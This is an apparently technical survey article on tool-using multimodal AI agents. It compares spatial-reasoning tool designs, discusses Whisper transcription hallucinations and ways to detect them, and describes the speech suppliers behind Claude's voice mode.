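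Models that perceive directly kept their lead on some other tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on a test of social cues in video, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4, and it also did better on long videos. With GPT-5.4 at its second-highest reasoning setting, blocking its access to images lowered its score on long videos from 58% to 41% but raised its OmniGAIA score from 61.4% to 64.4%. Chen and colleagues infer that many existing test questions can be answered with text and shallow perception. Newer native models have also caught up on OmniGAIA. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) lists a score of 78.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash without an external agent program.

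### How S-Agent 2.0 divides the work

A coding agent can keep a frame or a transcript and examine it again, which the question-answering tools in OmniGAIA don't allow. In *S-Agent 2.0*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a set of perception tools around this ability. Their system answers questions about three-dimensional space, such as which way a camera moved between two photographs. It combines an ordinary coding agent with a collection of commands and needs no extra training.

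The general model identifies the objects the question concerns and names them in ordinary words. SAM 3, a later version of SAM, then produces a *mask* for each object, marking the pixels it covers. Another specialised model, Depth Anything 3, estimates depth and camera positions from the pictures. The software combines the results into a 3D model of the scene and stores each object's name, position, extent and orientation, where known, in a *scene memory*. Later commands refer to objects by name, so the general model doesn't have to copy coordinates from one step to the next.

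One test question asks where a clock would be for someone who stands by a projector and faces a sink. Nobody in the video is standing there, so SAM 3 has no such person to find. A simplified set of commands for this question could look like this:

```
recon
segment       --prompt projector --prompt sink --prompt clock
drop          --instance f12:3
add_instance  --name observer --at-map f12:240,310 --facing sink
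side          --observer observer --of clock
```

The first command builds the 3D scene, and the second finds the three objects. The software saves each picture with the masks drawn on it, and the model can open these files to check the masks. If region 3 in frame 12 turns out to be the clock's reflection in a window, the model removes it with `drop`. The model then uses `add_instance` to place an imaginary observer beside the projector on an overhead map of the room, and turns the observer towards the sink. The last command calculates the clock's direction from there.

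With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the general model, S-Agent 2.0 correctly answered "right". The same model answered "left" in SpatialClaw, an earlier system that Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) built at NVIDIA and that has the same perception specialists. SpatialClaw lets the model write and run its own code, one step at a time, on masks and depth maps.

S-Agent 2.0's replies contain both numbers and a plain sentence. In one example, the reply places a desk 1.04 metres in front of an imagined seated person, 1.03 metres to the left and 0.21 metres above, and summarises this as "FRONT-LEFT". The example also shows a remaining weakness, because the model had the person facing the wrong way and the software then calculated a precise direction from a viewpoint the question hadn't asked about.

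### Results and ablations

Gong and colleagues tested the system mainly on ReVSI, which uses videos of indoor scenes, and MMSI-Bench, which uses several images of one scene. In the rows without tools, the same coding agent worked without the perception commands. GPT-6 answered directly:

| Model | ReVSI | MMSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B without perception tools | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with S-Agent 2.0 | 82.3% | 66.5% |
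| Gemini 3.8 Flash without perception tools | 80.9% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with S-Agent 2.0 | 90.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-6, direct answer | 84.2% | 71.0% |

The tools brought a 27-billion-parameter open model close to GPT-6 and moved Gemini 3.8 Flash past it. The stronger model gained less from them, particularly on ReVSI, where it gained 9.6 points and the weaker model gained 20.5. The gains may shrink further as general models catch up with specialists at particular tasks. According to *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra already beats a specialist at finding objects in flat images and comes close to one at outlining them in video, but results for depth and other 3D tasks still vary widely between general models.

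Gong and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time, with Qwen3.8-27B as the general model:

| Version | ReVSI | MMSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 82.3% | 66.5% |
| Replies contain only bare values | 81.1% | 65.2% |
| No scene memory | 79.8% | 63.0% |
| Model cannot add or drop objects | 76.4% | 57.7% |

The model's ability to edit the scene mattered most. In three full test runs, the agent added at least one object on 26% to 48% of questions and dropped at least one on 21% to 40%. The experiment removed the add and drop commands together, so it doesn't show which was more important. Adding objects seems more important, since questions about an imagined viewpoint are hard to answer by measurement without it.

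The plain-language sentences contributed surprisingly little. When Gong and colleagues added their measuring commands, including the sentences, to SpatialClaw, its scores rose by a point or less. Other researchers found larger effects from the form of a tool's output. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) describes a method that rewrites raw visual output as short structured text, which improved existing tool-using systems by about 18% on depth and location tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' ablation, clearer tool descriptions and more readable outputs together added 3.4 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, and letting the model reuse images from earlier steps added 3.1 more.

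### A short answer or a measurement

The two interfaces can conflict. In one example, the task is to tell from two photographs taken from a moving car which way the camera is moving, and the correct answer is backward.

In SpatialClaw, Gemini 3.8 Flash reconstructed the scene and calculated that the camera had moved −11.6 metres along its forward direction, or backward. It also queried a separate vision model, much as an agent in OmniGAIA would. The vision model answered that the car was going forward because the road markings were getting closer. Gemini rechecked the photographs, reached the same conclusion and submitted "forward", which was wrong. In S-Agent 2.0, Gemini received a reply that the camera had moved "10.85 m BACKWARD", with a note advising against recalculating the motion from the pictures, and gave the right answer.

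A tool that returns a short answer is convenient and can cover anything a user might ask, from a speaker's accent to the colour of a coat, but the agent has little to check the answer against. It can ask again, but the same model may repeat its mistake on the same file. With S-Agent 2.0, the agent can open the mask behind a measurement, delete a false object and measure again. This works only for properties that the commands can calculate, and the depth estimates can be wrong. A measurement can also mislead if the agent asks the wrong question, as the example of the seated person's heading showed.

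Speech tools mostly fall between these two designs. A transcript with timestamps is reusable, and an agent can later search it for things nobody asked about when the specialist produced it. But a text-only model cannot replay the audio to check whether the transcript missed a "not", whereas a general model with vision can compare a mask with the photograph.

No experiment here gave the same agent both interfaces for the same tasks, and OmniGAIA's questions are mostly about facts, while S-Agent 2.0's are about geometry. Cho and colleagues made the nearest comparison. They kept the model (Gemma 4 31B) and the perception tools the same and changed only how the model used the tools. Averaged over 20 tests, the model scored 53.4% without tools, 55.2% when it had to write one complete program before seeing any results, 56.7% with separate tool calls in a fixed format, and 59.9% when it could write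 code step by step and inspect every result. HuggingGPT had the same limitation as the single program, because it fixed its plan before any specialist ran.

### When tools lower a strong model's score

On ReVSI's questions about relative direction, such as the one about the clock, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 78.3% when it answered directly. SpatialClaw's tools lowered its score to 63.3%, while S-Agent 2.0's raised it to 97.6%. SpatialClaw did raise the score of the weaker Qwen3.8-27B on the same questions, from 63.8% to 77.8%.

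Gong and colleagues studied SpatialClaw's failures and found that the tools had usually returned correct measurements, which the general model then misread or ignored. The model reversed the sign of a rotation, read a number in the wrong coordinate system, or judged by eye instead of using the measurement. In one case it stated a geometric rule correctly and then wrote code that did the opposite. Such mistakes can spoil more correct answers for a model that already gets almost four in five questions right than for a weaker one.

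SpatialClaw's own developers also report losses, as do Gong and colleagues, who built a competing system. SpatialClaw raised the average score of Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model its developers tested, from 57.3% to 60.4%, but lowered its score on SpatialTree, a broad test of spatial ability, from 65.1% to 60.0%. Some rival toolkits lowered even the average score. SpaceTools lowered Gemma 4 31B's average from 53.4% to 48.7%, perhaps because its designers expected users to train the model to work with it.

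Zhou and colleagues found similar contrasts on 22 vision tests. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Luna alone scored 45.8%, and its tokens cost $0.58 per thousand questions. Inside Codex, it scored slightly lower, at 43.8%, and the token cost more than doubled to $1.29. With OpenVLHarness, it scored 56.5% at a token cost of $0.92. These figures exclude the cost of running the tools. The stronger GPT-6 Astra improved on all 22 tests with OpenVLHarness, and its average rose from 60.3% to 70.2%.

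Too much tool output can also reduce accuracy. In *AuTAgent* (2026), researchers tested Qwen2-Audio, an older audio model, with six sound-analysis tools. The best single tool raised its accuracy slightly, to 52.2%, but giving it the results of all six at once lowered its accuracy to 40.9%, well below its score without tools. The researchers attribute the drop to irrelevant results that distracted the model.

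Many other tool calls make no difference. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) reports that six models using image tools while they reason showed little or no improvement over direct answers, despite using far more tokens. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), models often scored about as well with their tools switched off, because many calls only confirmed what the model could already work out.

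Developers can check for both problems by running the same tasks with and without the tools and comparing the results for each type of question. An overall average can hide a drop on one type. SpatialClaw raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's average on ReVSI from 77.0% to 79.7%, even though the model's score on relative direction fell by 15 points.

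## When Whisper invents sentences

In most of SpatialClaw's failures, the tools returned correct measurements and the general model misused them, but specialised models can also return wrong output. OpenAI's Whisper sometimes adds whole sentences that nobody spoke, which researchers call *hallucinations*. These have the same fluent style as the correct text around them, so a general model that has only the transcript cannot distinguish them from what was said.

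### What researchers found in 2023

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside study. The researchers used almost 40 hours of English interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes speech slow and broken, and the rest were a control group. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's hosted Whisper service in April and May 2023.

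To find invented text, the researchers transcribed the segments twice, because invented words tended to change between transcripts while real words usually stayed the same. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers then checked the suspicious segments by hand.

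The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. The true rates were probably higher, because this method misses any invented text that comes out the same twice.

The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful. Some fell into more than one category:

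| Kind of harm | Share | What the speaker described | What Whisper added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual content or stereotypes | 19% | A boy taking an umbrella | "so he killed a number of people" |
| False names, relationships or health conditions | 13% | A girl asking her father to rescue a cat | "That's my daughter." |
| False authority, such as a video presenter's phrases | 8% | Cinderella dancing with the prince | "Thank you for watching!" |

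"Harmful" here means the text could mislead or upset someone; the study didn't trace whether anyone was actually harmed. The categories also vary in seriousness. An invented thank-you to viewers at the end of a fairy tale is harmless in most settings, but an invented killing in a police interview could be disastrous.

When the team retested the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12 of them, probably because OpenAI had updated it in late November. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI did not invent text in any of the segments. That comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers had chosen segments where Whisper had failed.

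*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, covered six services and again found invented text only in Whisper's output. The rate was at least 0.9%, and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases came from recordings of speakers with aphasia. The paper appeared in June 2026, but its transcripts date from October 2023, so it doesn't describe current services.

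### Whisper in hospitals

In an October Associated Press article, *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported that hospitals were using Whisper to transcribe medical visits. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the article and the study are not fully independent, but the reporters interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers. One developer had found invented text in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts, and a University of Michigan researcher had found it in eight of every ten transcripts inspected.

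These figures look incompatible with a rate of 1.4%, but the study counted short segments and the interviewees counted whole transcripts. If each ten-second segment has a 1.4% chance of an invention, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a recording of *n* segments is:

```
1 - (1 - 0.014)^n

10-minute visit (n = 60):    57%
1-hour meeting (n = 360):    99%
```

Whisper's invented sentences probably cluster around pauses, so they would affect fewer recordings than if they were spread evenly. Even so, a small rate of invention per sentence can easily produce a large share of transcripts with at least one invented sentence.

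According to the article, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits. The company had adapted the tool to medical language. The tool also summarised each conversation, so a second model was working from the transcript.

OpenAI replied that it was continually studying how to reduce hallucinations and used researchers' findings in its updates. It had already warned customers against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla said it knew about the problem and was working on it, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. But its tool erased the original audio, for what the company called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can’t catch errors if you take away the ground truth." A doctor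 who doubted a sentence in a note would have had to check it from memory.

### Why silence produces text

Like Voxtral Transcribe 3, Whisper has an encoder for the sound and a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time. The decoder's choice depends on both the sound and the text so far. As a rough approximation:

```
chance of a word  =  fit with the sound  ×  likelihood after the previous words
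                     (rescaled so that all chances add up to 1)
```

Whisper doesn't calculate these two factors separately, but the formula shows what goes wrong in a pause. Silence fits every word equally badly, so the prediction depends on the previous words. Music and background noise have a similar effect because they contain little or no information about words.

When the audio is silent, Whisper should stop producing text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that this is what the decoder does worst, and blames training data for similar failures in models trained on Whisper's transcripts. Speech datasets usually consist of clips trimmed to the speech, so they contain very few examples whose correct transcript is empty.

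To measure how much such cutting hides, Zolkepli searched several collections for two signs of failure: words where a separate program detected no speech, and the same token six or more times in a row. The rates are per 8,000 clips:

| Collection | Clips with a failure |
|---|---|
| YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| Meetings recorded from a distance | 2.94% |
| Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech | 0.41% |
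| Company earnings calls | 0.39% |
| European Parliament speeches | 0.05% |

Pauses also help explain the difference between speaker groups. In Koenecke and colleagues' recordings, 41% of the time for speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Within each group, however, segments where Whisper invented text had only slightly more silence than the others (42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia), so pauses can't be the whole cause. Mei and colleagues also found that aphasia still predicted invented text after they accounted for pauses and background noise.

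The presenter's phrases suggest that Whisper learned from video subtitles. As evidence, Koenecke and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube for GPT-4's training. Those reports concern what Whisper transcribed, so they are only indirect evidence about its own training data.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Whisper large-v3, a version from late 2023, still has about 4.6 million downloads a month. Zolkepli tested it on audio without any speech and compared it with a version that the Malaysian company Mesolitica had trained further, partly on non-speech audio:

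| Test | Whisper large-v3 | Mesolitica's version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote words on room noise (42 clips) | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words on music (600 clips) | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words on other sounds (1,168 clips) | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Recovered phrases that someone really spoke | 69.8% | 41.1% |
| Word error rate on clear English speech | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Mesolitica's version invents far less text but also omits real speech. It returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase. Zolkepli concludes that the model learned to write less in general rather than to recognise silence.

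To fix this, Zolkepli added synthetic recordings of a voice saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so that the model had examples where the phrase was right as well as examples where it was wrong. The best version wrote words for only one of the 42 room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On a harder set of real recordings without voices, it still wrote words for 47.8%, down from 99.9%.

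Other tests of large-v3 produced different rates. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (January 2025) found that it produced text on 40.3% of inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (June 2026). The tests used different sounds, and the definition of an invention can also vary. In Zolkepli's test, large-v3's rate rises to 100% if a lone full stop counts.

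The problem is no longer specific to OpenAI, as Koenecke and colleagues regarded it in early 2024. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, tested newer systems on noise that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Fun-ASR did so for 29.3%. The researchers' own model, which they trained to estimate how uncertain the sound was, did so for 4.5%.

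The same family of models seems to hallucinate very rarely on recordings of actual speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports hallucinations in only 0.014% of English samples for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, and in 0.345% of samples that switch between languages. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) gives the same figures for that model. Because these tests used speech, they don't show that one noise file in four could produce text.

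OpenAI reports that its newer models have also improved. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, says that a December 2025 version of GPT-4o mini Transcribe produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 on noise and silence, and about 70% fewer than earlier GPT-4o transcription models. These figures imply that the earlier GPT-4o models invented about a third as much as Whisper v2. OpenAI gave no absolute rates, so customers can't tell how often the new model still invents text.

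### How a low word error rate hides invention

The word error rate is undefined for a silent clip, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. Test collections therefore consist of speech, where Whisper rarely invents sentences.

In a long recording, an invented sentence barely changes the error rate. Suppose an hour of speech contains 9,000 words and the transcript has 315 errors, a rate of 3.5%. An invented twelve-word sentence about a drug the patient never took would raise the rate to 3.63%, the same increase as twelve misspelt names.

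A reader can often correct an ordinary transcription mistake. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", which anyone would recognise as "orchestra violins". An invented sentence is grammatical and often fits the topic, so the reader has no similar clue that it is wrong.

Mei and colleagues' comparison of six services shows that average error rates can be misleading. Microsoft's service had the highest word error rates, 17% for speakers with aphasia and 9% for the control group, but no confirmed inventions. Whisper had lower error rates but was the only service with confirmed inventions. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, a study of 20 transcription models, that models with low error rates can still produce dangerous inventions and that some with high error rates produce very few.

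The same caution applies to rankings of current services. Half of Artificial Analysis's accuracy score comes from parliamentary speeches and earnings calls, and fewer than one in 200 clips of either kind failed in Zolkepli's search. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a service will handle a consultation with long pauses well.

### When a model has both the recording and the transcript

A general model with native audio could compare the recording with the specialist's transcript. This only works if it relies on the audio when the two disagree. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested this with 57,602 examples in eight languages. Each paired a short recording of natural speech with a transcript in which one detail was wrong, such as a number, an adjective, a time of day or a "not".

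The model then had to choose between two answers, one that matched the recording and one that matched the transcript. The prompt warned that the transcript might be incorrect and told the model to answer from what it heard. Billa measured how often it followed the text anyway:

```
text dominance = answers that follow the text /
                 (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the audio)
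```

As a control, Billa replaced the recording with Whisper's transcript of it, so that the model had to choose between two texts, with the same information about which one to trust:

| Model | Recording against altered text | Whisper's transcript against altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.9% |
| Ultravox | 48.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2% | not tested |

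Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone, so poor hearing can't explain its result. Poor hearing could explain part of Qwen2-Audio's result, since that model scored only 77.9%. In the control, where both sources were text, Gemini and GPT-4o could follow the instruction, but they had much more difficulty giving priority to sound. Gemini also followed the wrong text much more often in the Chinese examples (31.8%) than in the English ones (8.1%).

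The wording of the prompt had a large effect. On the English and Japanese examples, Gemini followed the transcript 19.0% of the time with the standard warning, 7.9% when told to ignore the transcript completely, and 3.8% when told that it was deliberately corrupted. A developer who used either of the stronger prompts in a product would probably lose some of the benefit of correct transcripts.

Requiring Gemini to transcribe the recording before answering made matters worse, raising the figure to 33%. Li and Shi found that transcribing first improved long reviews, but their model was not given a wrong transcript. Billa suggests that the extra step makes the model rely more on text in general.

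All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Each conflict also involved one changed detail in real speech, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would treat a whole sentence paired with silent audio.

### Predicting a bad transcript from the encoder

A model could also judge whether a recording is clear enough for it to answer. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to recordings and asked Qwen2-Audio whether its transcription would be reliable. The model usually predicted that it would be, even for recordings it then transcribed badly. Showing it one good and one bad example helped only a little.

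The researchers then examined the model's encoder instead of its stated opinion. They trained a small classifier on the encoder's output to predict whether Qwen2-Audio's transcript of a recording would have an error rate of zero, up to 10%, up to 30%, or higher. To label the recordings, they adjusted the noise on each one until they found the levels at which the model's error rate crossed these limits. The noise level alone would have been a poor label because the same amount of noise can ruin one sentence and leave another intact.

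They scored the classifier by macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives each class equal weight:

| Basis for the prediction | Familiar kinds of recording | New kinds of recording |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder classifier | 81.1% | 78.1% |
| Probabilities of the words in the transcript | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Exact level of the added noise | 57.9% | 51.6% |

The classifier adds about 0.05% to the encoder's size and runs before the model writes anything. An assistant could therefore ask the user to repeat a question instead of answering one it had misheard.

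This experiment used only recordings that contained speech, so it didn't test inventions over silence. Aparin and colleagues studied those in Whisper and found similar evidence. The encoder's output differs measurably depending on whether the model goes on to invent text. By adjusting that output while the model ran, they reduced the rate at which large-v3 invented text on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. In both models, the encoder's output contains signs of a likely invention that the decoder doesn't use, much as Ultravox's encoder supplied information about emotion that its language model didn't use.

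These methods require access to the encoder, so a customer who receives only text cannot use them. A transcription company could add a reliability score to its service, and a developer with open weights could build one.

### Correcting a transcript without hearing it

A general model that cannot process sound can still try to repair a transcript using its knowledge of language. In *generative error correction*, the specialist returns several candidate transcripts and a language model writes a final version from them. When the transcripts are already good, this often makes them worse, because the language model changes correct words.

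*Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (Yang, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes a method for teaching the language model when to leave a transcript alone. For each utterance, the model either writes a correction (*acts*) or keeps the specialist's first choice (*abstains*). It decides using a short text file of rules for one subject area. One rule reads, "keep the verbatim ASR token; do not normalize".

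The model also writes these rules. It corrects practice transcripts, and a program compares the results with the true text. The model then proposes small changes to the file based on what it got right and wrong, and the program accepts a change only if it improves the score on a separate set of recordings. Neither the specialist nor the language model is trained, and a person can read or edit the file.

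Most of the rules that survived were instructions to change less. On financial news, the rules reduced the share of edits that damaged a correct word from 64% to 35%. Across ten collections, the word error rate fell from 8.36% to 7.52%. On clear read speech, where Whisper's error rate was 1.8%, correction raised it to 2.4% without rules and to 1.9% with one version of the method, so leaving the transcript alone more often would have been better still.

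This method suits misspelt names and misheard terms, but it works poorly on invented sentences because the language model receives only text. An invented "Thank you for watching" looks like a normal sentence, and a rule to keep the specialised model's words would preserve it.

### Choosing between two transcripts

A model that can hear may do better by selecting a transcript than by rewriting one. For recordings from Taiwan, Xie, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *TW-Sound580K*, ran two transcription models, Whisper and SenseVoice, and had an audio model choose between their outputs. It calculated the *perplexity* of each transcript *h*, given the audio:

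```
perplexity(h) = exp( -(1/n) × sum of log P(word i | earlier words, audio) )
```

Here *n* is the number of words. The value is low when the audio model assigns each word a high probability, and the system keeps the transcript with the lower value. If both specialised models return nothing, the system treats the recording as sound without speech and uses the audio alone.

The researchers then asked questions about the recordings. The audio model answered 43.8% correctly without a transcript, 44.5% with SenseVoice's, 46.4% with Whisper's, and 47.5% when it could choose. The gain over Whisper alone is about 20 questions out of 1,794, and it requires more time and memory. Perplexity can also miss invented text, because the audio model may assign a high probability to a common phrase such as "thank you for watching" for the same reason that Whisper invented it.

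Xie and colleagues also used agreement between the specialists to filter their training data, discarding speech recordings on which the two transcripts differed too much. This filter, together with other checks on the data, raised the final score to 49.1%. A text-only caller can also compare transcripts, since this doesn't require hearing the audio.

### Checks for a caller that cannot hear

Some services return a confidence score for each token. OpenAI's *Create transcription* includes an example in which a caller says, "Hey, my knee is hurting and I want to see the doctor tomorrow ideally." The GPT-4o transcription model gave "knee" a probability of over 99.9%, "ideally" 56% and "Hey" only 35%. Harmless words can therefore get low scores, and invented words can get high ones because the rest of a stock phrase is easy to predict once it has begun. The GPT-4o model that labels speakers doesn't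 return these scores, so a developer may have to choose between the two features.

The hosted version of Whisper returns measures for each segment, including the average token score, the probability that there was no speech, and a compression ratio. Repetitive text has a high compression ratio, so this measure can reveal a loop. In its documentation, OpenAI advises treating a segment as silent if the no-speech probability is above 1.0 and the average score is below −1. A probability cannot exceed 1.0, so this test, applied literally, would never identify a silent segment.

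A general model can use such scores only if the tool passes them on. In the robot system described in *HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the listening tool reports its confidence and can request clarification, and the main model can then ask the person what they meant.

The application still has the audio even when the general model cannot process it. It can run a small speech-detection program to find the stretches with speech, then compare them with the transcript's timestamps. Text from a stretch where the program finds no speech is suspect. Marking that text is safer than removing such stretches before transcription, which greatly raised Whisper's error rate on whispered speech in a test by Mansoor and colleagues.

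**Lists of known inventions.** Whisper often invents the same phrases. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled the most common ones into a "Bag of Hallucinations" to use as a filter, and Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. Such a filter also deletes a listed phrase when someone really says it, and it can't catch an invention about a particular patient.

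Koenecke and colleagues' method is to run Whisper twice on the same audio and compare the results, which costs twice as much as a single run and needs no other supplier. Their totals imply that 125 of the 187 segments produced inventions in both runs and 62 in only one. The check depends on some randomness in Whisper's output. OpenAI's hosted Whisper adds randomness automatically when a result fails certain tests, which may be why the inventions changed. A copy that always picks the most likely token will tend to repeat the same invention.

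**A second transcriber.** A model from another developer is less likely to invent the same sentence, and the cheapest services add little to the cost. But Distil-Whisper and NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 were trained on Whisper's transcripts, so they are less independent of Whisper than they appear. Their developers filtered the transcripts first, but Zolkepli argues that filtering removes the evidence of the fault without correcting it. That argument isn't settled, since *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites an earlier finding that Distil-Whisper invents less than Whisper on long recordings. When two transcripts disagree, a text-only model also can't tell from the disagreement which one is wrong. If only one contains a sentence about medication, one specialist could have invented it or the other could have missed it.

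**The recording.** Only the audio can settle such a disagreement, and a person has to listen to it if no available model can. Timestamps make this quick, as with Ruth's sentence about the budget. Keeping recordings creates a privacy risk, which is why Nabla erased them. A medical service could reduce that risk by marking the doubtful passages for listening and keeping each recording only until the clinician has approved the note. But then no one could check an error noticed a month later, so how long a service keeps recordings should depend on how long people will rely on the note.

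## How Claude's voice mode relies on outside suppliers

The model behind Claude's voice mode cannot process sound, so other systems convert the user's speech to text and the model's replies to speech. Rules about how long to keep a recording have to cover every company that receives it. Anthropic has named the outside company that produces speech for its business customers, but its documentation contradicts itself about who produces the transcripts.

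No current Claude model, including Claude Fable 5.2, accepts or produces sound, according to Anthropic. *Claude Fable 5.1*, AWS's guide to the previous version, marks audio, speech and video as unsupported.

### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose a user has connected a calendar and says, "Push my three o'clock back fifteen minutes." The app first has to detect when the user has finished speaking. Anthropic's *Use voice mode* describes two ways to do this. In hands-free mode, the default, the app listens continuously and treats a natural pause as the end of a turn. In push-to-talk mode, the user holds down a button while speaking. Anthropic recommends push-to-talk in noisy places because background sound can cause false interruptions.

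A speech-to-text system then transcribes the request. On the web and in the desktop app, the user's words appear in the message box, which is consistent with the model receiving text rather than the recording. According to Anthropic's *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026), voice mode doesn't detect the user's language, so the user has to choose it in the settings or ask Claude to switch.

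Claude reads the text together with the earlier conversation, asks for permission to use the calendar, and writes a tool call. Once the calendar returns a result, Claude writes a confirmation, and a text-to-speech system reads it aloud in one of a few preset voices.

| Stage | Receives | Returns | Who runs it, as far as Anthropic has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | The user's voice | Text | Unclear |
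| Claude | Text of the conversation, tool results | Text, tool calls | Anthropic |
| Text to speech | Text of the reply | Sound | ElevenLabs, for business customers |

Anthropic hasn't published a diagram of this sequence, but it follows from the inputs and outputs the models support. An Anthropic spokesperson partly confirmed it in Engadget's *Claude's voice mode just got smarter*, describing a design in which Claude listens, pauses to think and then responds. The sequence is a three-stage cascade of the kind OpenAI recommends to developers.

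If the transcript contained "fifty" by mistake, Claude would have no sound to check it against. The request for permission might reveal the mistake if it included the number and the user was paying attention. Dictation, a separate feature, gives the user a better chance to catch such errors than a hands-free conversation, where a pause is enough to send the words. According to Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation*, dictated words stay in the message box, where the user can edit them before sending.

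The design also limits one use Anthropic suggests, rehearsing an important conversation and asking Claude for feedback on "your communication style". Claude could identify a rambling answer or a weak argument from a transcript, but it could comment on a flat voice or a rushed delivery only if the transcription service described them in words, which Anthropic doesn't mention.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about its suppliers

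BusinessGhana's *Anthropic launches a voice mode for Claude* cites a March 2025 *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was discussing voice features with Amazon and with ElevenLabs, a company that specialises in synthetic speech. Voice mode launched that May. On 29 May, Anthropic added ElevenLabs to its list of *sub-processors*, the outside companies that help it process personal data it handles for customers.

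According to a notice cited in *Using voice mode on Claude Mobile Apps* (Willison, 2025), ElevenLabs supported text to speech in the Claude for Work mobile apps. Willison could not tell who supplied speech to text. Claude's apps had already offered dictation for some time, and that feature might have used Anthropic's own technology or something like Whisper.

In *Anthropic's Claude uses Elevenlabs technology for speech features* (2025), The Decoder inferred that Anthropic either had not trained its own audio models or had not made them good enough. That is plausible, but a company can also buy a component to keep its staff on other work.

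The sub-processor list has changed little for voice since then. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' legal documents, has copies from 9 and 21 July 2026, both with the same 20 companies. They list ElevenLabs for text to speech, with the United States as its location and Claude for Work as the only product. They list no company for speech to text.

This absence doesn't prove that Anthropic does its own transcription. The list includes Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "cloud infrastructure" for every Claude product, and all three also sell transcription. One of them could be transcribing Claude users' speech under that description, but the list doesn't show that any of them is.

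The list is also a poor guide to consumer products. According to a 2024 version of Anthropic's *Subprocessor List*, it covers data Anthropic handles as a processor, for example on behalf of a business customer. The 2026 versions include some suppliers for the consumer plans, such as the payment company Stripe and two identity-checking companies, but list ElevenLabs only for the business product. Someone with a personal subscription therefore can't tell from the list whose technology reads Claude's answers aloud.

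Anthropic gives more detail about dictation, but its pages conflict on whether an outside company transcribes the audio. *Use dictation in Office agents*, in a copy from May 2026, says that audio goes to no third-party service and stays "entirely on Anthropic’s infrastructure". The undated *Use dictation in Claude for M365* says that Anthropic uses "a contracted speech-to-text subprocessor" to transcribe it. Both pages say that the same transcription service handles dictation in the Claude apps.

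Anthropic may have hired the supplier after writing the first page, stopped using one after writing the second, or made a mistake in either. A supplier's model could also run on servers that Anthropic controls, which would make both pages partly right. Neither page names the supplier or mentions voice mode, so even a reader who knew which page was current could only infer that voice mode uses the service it describes.

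According to the pages, nobody keeps the audio after transcription. Anthropic's *What personal data is collected when using dictation* adds that the company doesn't train its models on users' voices, although it may train on the transcribed text if a consumer has allowed it to use their chats. Anthropic says it saves a text transcript of voice mode conversations in the chat history. A user who later disputes the transcript would therefore probably have no recording to check it against.

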